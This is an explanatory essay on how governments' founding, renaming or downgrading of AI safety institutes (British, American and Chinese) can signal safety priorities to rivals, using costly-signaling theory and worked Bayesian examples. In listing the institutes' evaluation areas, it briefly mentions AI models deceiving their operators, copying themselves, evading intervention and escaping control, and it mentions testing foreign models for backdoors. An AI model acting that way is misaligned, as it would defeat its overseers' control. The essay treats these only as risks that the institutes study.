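# Creating, Renaming or Downgrading National AI Safety Institutes as Signals to Rivals

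## What national AI safety institutes are and why a rival would watch them

An AI safety institute is a national body, either part of a government or backed by one, that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and other governments followed. In February 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. That same month, a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart in Paris. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025 and renamed the body again in autumn 2026.

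Each of these changes gave foreign governments reason to ask what it revealed about the country's safety priority, meaning how much speed, money or advantage the country will give up to reduce severe risks from AI. A government can more easily hold back a dangerous system if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to press ahead, it may decide that caution will only lose it the lead.

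### What an institute does

Two countries can both have an "AI safety institute" and be worried about quite different things, because the label covers a wide range of bodies. *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defines an institute as any government-backed organization whose job is to reduce the risks of AI; for some institutes, that job centers on catastrophic risks. Some work mainly on harms that people already suffer, such as privacy violations, biased systems and AI-generated images of child abuse. Others concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and on dangers such as attacks on critical infrastructure or an AI system that escapes human control.

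The fullest early description of the job is in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers gave the new body three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on making them safe, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Both safety and security were in its scope from the start. They expected the early evaluations to cover four areas:

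- Dual-use capabilities: how far a model could help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation, or obtain biological or chemical weapons.
- Societal impacts: bias, loss of privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy, which the institute would study partly after release, from usage data and incident reports.
- System safety and security: whether a model's safeguards hold when testers attack them.
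- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself, adapt when people try to intervene, or help to build more powerful AI.

The government gave two reasons for doing this work itself. First, most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

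Ministers also limited the British institute's role. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would have no responsibility for release decisions, so a developer could still release a model that the institute's testers found alarming. For a foreign observer, an institute of this kind is decent evidence that a government wants to know about the risks, but much weaker evidence that it would stop anything.

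The American institute had a stronger connection with technical standards because the Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has worked on measurement for more than a century. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide test environments for researchers and work with similar institutes in allied and partner countries.

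An institute's work depends heavily on access to developers' models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give it access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest ways for the companies to make the models safer. Testing before release, called pre-deployment evaluation, is the most valuable service an institute can offer because the developer can still fix what the testers find.

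The American center has since taken on a wider range of work. According to NIST, in April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It has also carried out a joint exercise with the British institute and published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra capability a person gains from using an AI system. The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

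### Bletchley Park, with China in the room

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first institute on October 26, 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organizations developing it, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He said that Britain had already put £100 million into a taskforce on the subject, more than any other country had spent on AI safety. The institute grew out of that taskforce, so the British body had already changed its name once before anyone read a new name as a retreat. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, described the change from taskforce to institute as a move to a more permanent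 structure.

The Commerce Department announced the American institute on November 1, while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were attending the summit. The institute was to carry out part of the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed earlier that week. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

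China attended the summit. Sunak had defended the invitation in his speech, saying that no serious strategy for AI could omit at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The signatories warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety.

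Chinese officials therefore closely observed the two governments setting up their institutes. They could also see that the American plan was to cooperate with "ally and partner nations", a group that did not obviously include China. When the institutes formed an international network in 2024, China was not among the initial members.

### Stand-alone bodies and networks

Singer and colleagues count ten jurisdictions that had launched an institute by the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. As the number grew, the original concern with catastrophe faded. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither raised the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

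The form of the institutes also changed. Britain and the United States had each set up a new government organization, but Canada, France and India spread the task across existing institutions, as did China with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). DigiChina counted eight members on the association's website, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank.

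The difference affects what an outsider can measure. A stand-alone body has its own payroll and budget line, so a cut is visible. Singer and colleagues put the British institute at £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. They could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget for the Chinese association, although several of its members were already testing models for dangerous capabilities before it existed. A government can therefore announce a network without paying for much new work, and could let it decline without a visible cut.

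### The changes in question

Four events since 2025 call for interpretation.

| Date | Country | Before | After | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (both UK AISI) | Announcement at the Munich Security Conference |
| February 2025 | China | No national institute | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Launch beside the Paris AI Action Summit |
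| June 2025 | United States | AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department reform |
| Autumn 2026 | United States | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Government-wide change of vocabulary |

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, made the British change, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. NIST (2025) told its staff and partners about the first American change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to "reform" the institute into CAISI, which would stay inside NIST.

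The evidence dates the second American change only to within two weeks. On September 30, 2026, Leong (2026) reported the president's order giving artificial intelligence a new official name in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. On the same day, NIST modified its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). By October 12, Reuters was using the center's present name in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

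A rival can learn very little about the small American center from that last renaming, because the whole federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. But in his speech three years earlier, Sunak had used the term for the kind of AI that humanity might lose control of completely. A reader in Beijing who remembered this might take the center's new title for a sign of alarm or ambition.

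### Why look at an institute at all

A rival would prefer better evidence of what a country's leaders would do if a competitor was six months behind and a test showed that their own best model was dangerous. Leaders may not know this themselves, and if they do, they have reasons to keep it private. Much of the relevant testing is also secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered three departments to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the law firm Armstrong Teasdale's advisory *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A foreign analyst can learn that this process exists, but not its results or whether anyone acts on them.

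An institute is different because much of it is public. Anyone can read the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which limits the center's leading role in national-security testing to unclassified evaluations. The page also lists assessing "adversary" systems, including searching them for backdoors, among the center's tasks, so a Chinese reader learns that the center is studying Chinese models. A rival can just as easily follow an institute's name, job advertisements, published tests and foreign partners, and often its budget.

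This kind of scrutiny extends beyond American and British bodies to China's CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues studied the association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, as well as simpler details. They identified Tsinghua University as its center partly because its telephone number and address were both there, and they noted that its website seemed to exist only in English. But they could not establish its exact relationship with the Chinese government.

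The work a government makes public may still be a poor sample of what it does, and the public portion can shrink. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026 that the White House had reined in the American testing unit. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. A rival would find it hard to tell whether an institute stopped publishing because its government lost interest or because its findings became too sensitive to release.

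### Four questions, in order

To judge what a renamed institute shows about a government's safety priorities, an analyst has to start with what changed. The name is the most visible part and often the least important. An institute's tasks, legal powers, access to unreleased models and list of risks under study can all change or stay the same regardless of whether its name changes.

A rival can also look at what a government gives up when it changes an institute. Any government can rename an institute, whether or not it cares about severe risks. It is harder to give an institute more money and scarce technical staff, or to let it delay a valuable product, just for show. The same test applies to a downgrade, meaning a loss of mandate, money, staff, access or standing. If a renamed institute lost nothing of value, the new name may reflect only political taste.

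The intended audience may not have been foreign. Kyle made his announcement at a security conference. NIST introduced CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, which suggests a message to American companies. CnAISDA, by contrast, has an English website and launched in Paris, so it was plainly addressing people outside China. A rival can still draw conclusions from a message meant for someone else, but it should expect the wording to reflect what that audience wanted to hear.

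The last question is what the other side concluded. Answering it requires evidence about the observer, such as official statements, changes in policy, or a decision to seek or refuse contact. An analyst in Washington may correctly judge that a renaming was trivial, while officials in Beijing treat it as proof that the United States has stopped worrying about safety and base their policy on that reading. Scholars' published interpretations are the easiest evidence to find, but they may differ from what officials believe.

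## How much an institutional change can tell a rival

A government that wants its rival to slow down has reason to say that it takes AI safety seriously, whether or not it does. The rival knows this, so it cannot rely on an announcement or an institute's name alone. Political scientists have studied the same problem since the Cold War, mostly in threats of war. They usually advise asking how much an insincere government would have lost by doing the same thing.

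### Cheap talk

Robert Jervis drew the basic distinction in his 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. According to Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, Jervis separated signals of intention that an actor can send "on the cheap" from indices, which are evidence too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Scholars now call the first cheap talk and the second costly signals, and use the word "signal" for both.

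An institute's name is close to pure cheap talk, since any ministry can change it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by Yarhi-Milo, gives the standard reasoning: benign and malign governments could equally well take an action that requires no sacrifice, so an observer learns nothing credible from it.

Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) argues that even statements that take no money or effort can carry information if they are dangerous to make. A threat may damage the whole relationship between two states, so a state that cares little about the issue in dispute has a reason to keep quiet. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call private diplomatic assurances a standard case of cheap talk, but they still count diplomacy as noisy evidence,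 because officials who keep stressing the same goals give a rival some reason to believe them. By that reasoning, several years in which officials avoid the subject of safety are somewhat stronger evidence than one dropped word, which is very weak evidence.

### When a cost separates the sincere from the insincere

Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that whether an act is convincing depends on how much an insincere sender would lose by it, and that a sincere sender need not lose anything. An insincere government must stand to lose more from the act than it would gain from being believed, while a sincere government must stand to lose no more than it would gain. A loss to the sender is therefore not enough to make an act convincing.

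Suppose, using invented figures, that a sincere government and an insincere one would each gain 10 units if a rival believed they were sincere, because the rival would relax. Each would lose only 0.1 units by renaming its institute, so both would do it and the rival could not tell them apart. Giving the institute the power to delay dangerous models would lose the insincere government 15 units but the sincere one only 8, since it would have held some of those models back anyway. Only the sincere government would do it. If the sincere government's loss rose to 12, neither would, and the rival would again learn nothing.

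Yoder thinks this last problem is common when states try to reassure each other. A state can show determination by buying weapons it would want in a fight anyway, but to show peaceful intent it usually has to make itself more vulnerable, which hurts even a sincere state. Similarly, a government that lets its testers delay an AI model may fall behind a rival that doesn't. If sincere governments avoid strong signals for this reason, they will send only weak ones, which insincere governments can copy. A rival therefore should not treat the lack of a strong signal as proof of indifference.

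Patell and Guest raise a harder problem: the benefit of being believed may differ too. In their setting, an aggressive state gains *more* from reassuring its rivals than a restrained state does, because it plans to exploit them later. If a signal costs both kinds of government the same, it can distinguish them only if that cost is above the insincere government's benefit and no higher than the sincere one's. No cost meets both conditions when the insincere government benefits more. The same problem applies to signals that a government prioritizes AI safety, since a government that plans to race ahead gains a great deal if its rival slows down. Even spending a large sum of money may then fail to convince anyone, because the signal has to cost insincere governments more than sincere ones.

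### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying for something at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, typically because voters would punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, but this also creates a greater risk of war. Fearon added that real cases do not all follow this logic, and called that a puzzle.

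Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found two more by asking when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what the sender does later:

- Sunk costs: the sender pays now, and nothing it does later changes the amount.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays now, but can recover some of the cost by keeping its word. A government that builds bomb shelters gets some use from them only if it does go to war.
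- Installment costs: the sender will pay later whatever it does. Building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, and running it for decades is an installment cost.
- Tied hands: the sender will pay later, but only if it breaks its word.

Most real acts combine several of these types of cost. Installment costs have a special weakness, because the observer has to guess whether the sender will keep bearing them. Quek describes two discounts on these costs, one because they lie in the future and one because the sender may stop bearing them.

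Quek tested people's responses in four experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each experiment used one kind of cost and randomly set its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

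| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

Of the four types of cost, only reducible costs made a threat more believable than a costless one at the low level. Installment costs produced no clear gain even at the high level. Fearon had suspected something like this, since a half-hearted gesture may show that the sender was unwilling to make the full one. Still, 54% of the people who read a costless threat in the sunk-cost experiment found it credible.

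The respondents were ordinary Americans judging a threat between imaginary countries, so the scores are weak evidence of how Chinese or American officials would judge a promise of caution. They do suggest that a token budget may add nothing to the signal an institute's name sends.

### Grading the moves a government can make

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They classed public commitments to test models as tied hands, large investments in test facilities as sunk costs, sustained verification of AI systems as installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models as reducible costs. The changes a government can make to an institute can be classified the same way.

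| Move | What could make it costly | Why a rival might discount it |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Very little, apart from some mockery if the work does not match | A minister can change it again |
| New mandate | Tied hands, if legislators or journalists hold ministers to the text | Ministers can rewrite it or leave tasks undone |
| Yearly budget | Sunk cost for money spent, installment cost for money promised | The next budget can cancel the rest |
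| Statute | Tied hands, because repeal takes a public vote | The wording may leave gaps |
| Testing powers | Installment cost, each time a test delays a release | Officials may never use them |
| Published results | Tied hands, because officials cannot easily ignore a public warning | Officials choose what to publish |

Whether a mandate constrains a government depends on who would object if the government ignored it. Yoder finds that such audiences lend credibility to reassurances less reliably than to threats, and cites experiments in which people punished leaders less for breaking a promise of restraint than for backing down from a threat, or did not punish the broken promise at all. Patell and Guest similarly doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. A safety mandate has an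 advantage here because it is also a promise to the government's own citizens, who would suffer from an unsafe model as much as anyone.

Funding is better evidence than a mandate, but its purpose matters as well as its amount. Patell and Guest point out that research spending may signal little if the government would have paid for it anyway. Even a government that plans to break into other countries' power grids would want to know whether a new model can help someone do that, so a budget for such testing is weak evidence of caution. Funding for work that mainly gives officials grounds to delay their own companies' products would be stronger evidence, because an insincere government would have little use for that work.

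Some of this spending is also reducible in Quek's sense, because a government that builds a secure test laboratory and trains people to run it benefits from the investment only if it goes on to test models. If Quek's result about threats also applies here, a modest laboratory could be more convincing than its price suggests.

Quek notes that a government promising future payments sometimes needs to tie its hands as well. A law that obliges it to fund an institute for ten years would do this better than a minister's announcement. But how much a law binds a government depends on its wording. Patell and Guest give the example of a 2014 bill that would have made American presidents consult Congress on significant armed conflicts. It covered combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so a sudden attack with AI-derived weapons might have fallen outside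 it. An AI testing law could have a similar gap if it applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation and a developer built a dangerous model with less.

Granting the power to delay a release is the most convincing move in the table, provided that officials use it. Each delay brings a new loss, which is larger when the product is more valuable, and that is also when an insincere government would most want to stop using the power.

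A rival can learn much more from some published results than from others. When an institute reports serious flaws in a foreign competitor's model, it does its government almost no harm and may help its own industry. A report that embarrasses a leading domestic company is much harder to explain unless the government wanted the truth known. Even a sincere government takes a risk by publishing, because a detailed account of what a model can do may help people who would misuse it. CSET lists this tension between openness and security among the trade-offs of costly signaling.

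### A worked example

Few real acts completely separate sincere governments from insincere ones. Most are just more likely from one kind than the other. An observer can express this difference as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the act if the government gives safety high priority divided by its probability if the government gives safety low priority. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's new odds that the government gives safety high priority equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

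The figures that follow are invented. An analyst initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival government gives safety high priority. The rival then renames its institute and drops the word "safety". The analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a government would do this if it gave safety high priority, and a 40% chance if it gave safety low priority.

In a hypothetical group of 100 such governments, 40 give safety high priority, and 8 of these rename their institutes. Of the 60 that give it low priority, 24 do. Of the 32 governments that rename an institute, then, 8 give safety high priority, or 25%. Calculating with odds gives the same answer. The odds of high priority start at 40 to 60, or two-thirds. Renaming is half as common among high-priority governments, so it halves the odds to one-third, which is a probability of 25%.

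Now suppose the rival keeps the institute's name but cuts its budget deeply. The analyst puts the probability of this at 0.05 for a high-priority government and 0.5 for a low-priority one. Two of the 40 high-priority governments and 30 of the 60 low-priority ones would make the cut, so the analyst's belief that the rival is high-priority falls to 2 in 32, or about 6%. The cut is much stronger evidence than the new name because a government that cared about safety would rarely make it.

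What a government leaves unchanged is also evidence. On the same figures, if a rival could have cut the budget and did not, the analyst's belief would rise from 40% to about 56%. An analyst who notices only changes will tend to become more pessimistic than the evidence warrants.

The answer also depends on the analyst's starting estimate, so two analysts can both reason correctly about the same renaming and still disagree about the rival. Someone who began at 80% would still be at 67% after the renaming, while someone who began at 10% would end at about 5%.

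Real officials judge signals less systematically than this. Yarhi-Milo compared theories of how governments judge an adversary's intentions, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. These covered British views of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. The evidence best fitted what she calls selective attention. Leaders who already distrust an adversary notice costly acts that suggest hostility, and dismiss costly reassuring ones as tricks or domestic politics. Leaders also give weight to vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, and neglect dull but reliable evidence. Intelligence agencies focus on what they are used to counting, such as weapons.

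A word dropped from an institute's name is more vivid than a line in a budget table, so leaders may react more strongly to the name change even though it is weaker evidence. An analyst predicting their response has to account for this separately from the strength of the evidence.

### Counting one announcement twice

A government usually changes several things at once. Suppose a press release announces both a new name and a new mandate, and each, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. An analyst who multiplies the two gets a combined ratio of 0.25, which lowers a belief from 40% to 14%.

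This is correct only if the two changes are independent, meaning that once the analyst knows which kind of government it is, the name doesn't help predict the mandate. That is rarely true of changes announced in a single press release, because the same officials made one decision and then wrote a name and a list of tasks to suit it. If the mandate was bound to change once the name did, its ratio *given the new name* is 1, so the new mandate adds no evidence and the right answer is still 25%.

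The truth is usually somewhere between. A body called a center for standards might or might not keep a team that studies loss of control, so the analyst learns something more if the new mandate drops that work. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 after allowing for the name, the analyst's belief falls from 25% to about 21%, which is still well above 14%.

It is also easy to double-count news coverage. Ten articles about one announcement are one piece of evidence, and so are a minister's speech and the web page that repeats it. A budget cut a year later is better additional evidence because officials had time to decide otherwise, but it is not fully independent if they renamed the institute because they already planned the cut.

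Evidence can also point in opposite directions, which CSET discusses as a risk of sending several signals at once. Suppose the institute drops the word "safety" from its name but doubles its technical staff, and that the doubling is three times as likely from a high-priority government as from a low-priority one. If the two changes are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5 and the analyst's estimate rises from 40% to 50%.

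### Founding an institute and abolishing one

A government may found a safety institute for reasons other than concern about safety. It may want a seat at a summit, a link with foreign laboratories, or an answer for voters who ask what it is doing about AI. Once several countries have institutes, a government can look odd without one. An institute set up as a network of existing organizations, as in the Chinese case, also needs little new money. If 80% of governments that give safety high priority and 60% of those that give it low priority would found an institute under these conditions, a founding raises an analyst's estimate that the government gives safety high priority only from 40% to 47%.

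An institute that a government founds while behind in AI is weak evidence of what it would do if it caught up. Yoder argues that a rising state has strong reasons to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, and that this is one reason American observers found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s. A government that trails in AI gives up little by calling for caution, since caution mostly slows the leader.

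Abolishing an institute is different from founding one because few governments gain from looking careless. An insincere government should be happy to keep a small institute open to look responsible, and a sincere one has even less reason to close it. Closures are therefore rare among governments that care about AI safety and somewhat less rare among those that don't, so a closure can lower a rival's estimate of a government's sincerity a good deal more than a founding raises it.

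One exception is coercive bargaining, which Yoder contrasts with reassurance. In coercive bargaining, a state exaggerates its differences with the other side to win concessions. A government might want its rival to think it will race no matter what, hoping the rival will give up or offer better terms. It could then close an institute, or remove "safety" from its name, because doing so looks reckless.

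The more common exception arises in domestic politics, when a new administration removes or renames an institute only to mark a break with its predecessor. A rival can then learn what the new leaders think of the old ones, but not much about what they think of AI. The first lesson in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* is that not all signals are intentional. Yoder compares the problem to an equation with two unknowns, because an observer cannot work out how a state feels about one issue without knowing how much it cares about the others.

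In the worked example, if a new party has just taken power and tends to rename the institutions it inherits, the analyst might put the chance of a renaming at 0.6 for a high-priority government and 0.7 for a low-priority one. The analyst's belief that the government is high-priority then falls from 40% to about 36%, instead of to 25%.

A new government's wish to break with the past is a plausible explanation for both of the 2025 renamings. A Conservative government founded the British institute and a Labour one renamed it, and the American change came within months of President Trump's return to office. This motive cannot explain the American renaming of 2026, because the same administration had chosen the name it replaced, but the government-wide change of vocabulary can. An analyst should also check how the new leaders treated other inherited bodies. A break with the past is the likely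 motive if they renamed many of them and left their work alone, but not if they kept most of what they inherited and singled out the AI institute.

Even when a government changes an institute for innocent reasons, the change makes later signals less credible. Patell and Guest call the underlying problem "type shift". The people in charge change, and so do their aims, so a rival may learn nothing about the next government from an act that was credible from the last one. Fearon made a similar point about long-term promises, which are less closely tied to a particular leader than threats made in a crisis. A rival that sees a new party undo its predecessor's institute may be right to conclude that the new government cares about safety as much as the old one did. But it will also expect anything this government builds to last only until the next change of party.

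## Comparing the old and new mandates: the American institute's two changes of name

The Trump administration may have renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 mainly to break with its predecessor. Three published documents are enough to largely determine whether it also changed the institute's job: the Commerce Department's founding announcement of November 2023, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on June 3, and NIST's current page for the center under its third name.

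### Lining up the texts

An analyst starts by splitting each document into tasks, noting what each task involves, which risks or systems it covers and who the partners are. Some tasks in the later document will match earlier ones, perhaps in different words, and the rest are new. Earlier tasks with no match have been dropped. Keeping ministers' quotations separate from the tasks helps, because the quotations show what a minister wanted an audience to hear but don't assign work to the staff.

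It is fairer to compare the 2025 mandate with what the institute was doing just before the change than with the tasks officials listed in November 2023, before the institute existed. That list included no agreements with AI developers. A year later, the Department of Commerce reported that the institute had signed such agreements, tested an advanced model before its release, and created a safety consortium of about 280 members. Anyone who compared only the 2023 and 2025 texts would wrongly credit Lutnick with introducing voluntary agreements that he had inherited.

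| Subject | Founding announcement, November 2023 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Center's page, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust" | Serve as industry's main contact for testing and research on commercial AI | Same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models; authenticating AI-generated content | Guidelines on security; help for industry in writing voluntary standards | Same |
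| Agreements with developers | Not listed, but in place by 2024 | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Same |
| Risks to examine | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Same |
| Foreign AI | Not listed | Assess adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of competition; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
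| Partners at home | Universities, industry, government and civil society | Industry, other federal agencies and the intelligence community | Same |
| Role abroad | Coordinate with institutes in allied and partner countries | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; ensure US "dominance" of AI standards | Same |

### What the 2025 text kept and dropped

Testing continued through both changes of name. Under Lutnick's plan, the center would sign voluntary agreements and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. Work on chemical risks has continued under all three names. In February 2025, the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covered the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions, in October 2026.

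The power to delay a release would have been the most convincing sign of caution, but neither mandate included it, so the 2025 change could not take it away. Lutnick had described the approach a week earlier, at an awards ceremony on May 27. *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an ETCentric article citing the trade publication Deadline, reports that Lutnick spoke of giving people a place to go to ask "Is this a safe model?" and said the government would not regulate the models. On this account, the center would still check models for safety, but companies could choose whether to use the service.

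Most of what the new mandate drops lies outside national security. The words "safety" and "trust" appear in none of its six tasks. It omits the test environments for outside researchers and the standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and it no longer lists universities and civil society groups as partners.

A smaller change, from "emerging" to "demonstrable" risks, may matter more to people worried about catastrophe. In 2023 the institute was to help researchers evaluate the former, and in 2025 the center was to focus on the latter. Testers can demonstrate that a model gives a novice usable help with a chemical weapon by measuring that help. It is harder to demonstrate in advance that a future system will escape its operators' control. The new mandate still allows work on loss of control, because the three risks it names are only examples. The founding announcement did not list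 loss of control either. But a director who wanted to reject such work could now cite the new wording.

A task can also continue in practice after it is dropped from the list. The 2025 text omits cooperation with allied institutes, but the center has since run a joint exercise with the British institute.

Officials seem to have dropped "safety" from the name very late. Five days before Lutnick's statement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still included "safety". An early draft of the press release, seen by one of Axios' sources, gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including "engaging internationally".

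Officials had been ready to keep the word "safety", so its removal is poor evidence about the center's work. The removal is also unlikely to have been an oversight, since someone took the word out of a name already in draft. The tasks may have changed in those last days too. "Engaging internationally" could mean cooperating with other institutes, but it could also be a generous description of opposing their governments' regulations.

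### Testing whether the 2026 change was only a relabeling

The 2026 renaming is easier to check. Apart from replacing "AI" with "SI" throughout, NIST's current page lists the same six tasks as Lutnick did, in the same order and almost word for word. The only other two differences concern NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which the 2025 text named as a partner in work on standards and the current page replaces with "NIST staff". This change might reflect a reorganization inside NIST or just a wish for shorter text, and neither would bear on safety.

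Other details suggest that nobody reconsidered the center's job. The page still says the center "will serve" as industry's contact, more than a year after it took on that role. An archived copy of NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the page for the center under its second name, opens with the same statement. The current list of partner agencies includes the Department of Defense, although President Trump had ordered that it be renamed the Department of War.

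The relabeling resulted from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026, and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The new term covers whatever American law already counts as AI, which is any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a professional association of privacy specialists, calls the immediate change "linguistic".

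*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the new term to a speech at the United Nations a week earlier, in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared public hostility to AI and data centers would hold back the technology. The new term therefore had little to do with safety testing, and its intended audience was American voters. But in a YouGov poll that week, only 9% preferred "super intelligence", while 53% thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term.

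The order reached far beyond NIST. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended it to emails, speeches and official titles. The National Institutes of Health directs questions about the policy to its Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer. NIST would have had to replace "AI" in the center's name however much or little its leaders cared about safety. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a rival should hardly change its estimate.

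The order does not explain the whole name. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Officials instead chose "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which adds "advancing" and puts innovation ahead of standards. They may only have wanted an acronym close to the old one. Because the tasks did not change, the word order deserves very little weight.

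### What the comparison can miss

A foreign reader who does not know about the order could misread the center's tasks as well as its title. "Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Read that way, the task of assessing "the state of international SI competition" sounds like an admission that the United States is in a race to build one. Under its new name, the center has also issued practices for responding to incidents in what NIST calls "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". Someone translating that title needs the legal definition. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice to researchers, reprints the definition from the old law, with "Super" in brackets in place of "artificial".

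The definition could still change. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI for Congress and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Wiley thinks the proposal could affect the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards. Some lawmakers already use the term more narrowly. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House, said Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models close to or beyond the threshold of superintelligence, according to Giella. If a narrow definition became law and the center's page adopted it, the same six tasks would cover far fewer systems, even though their wording had not changed.

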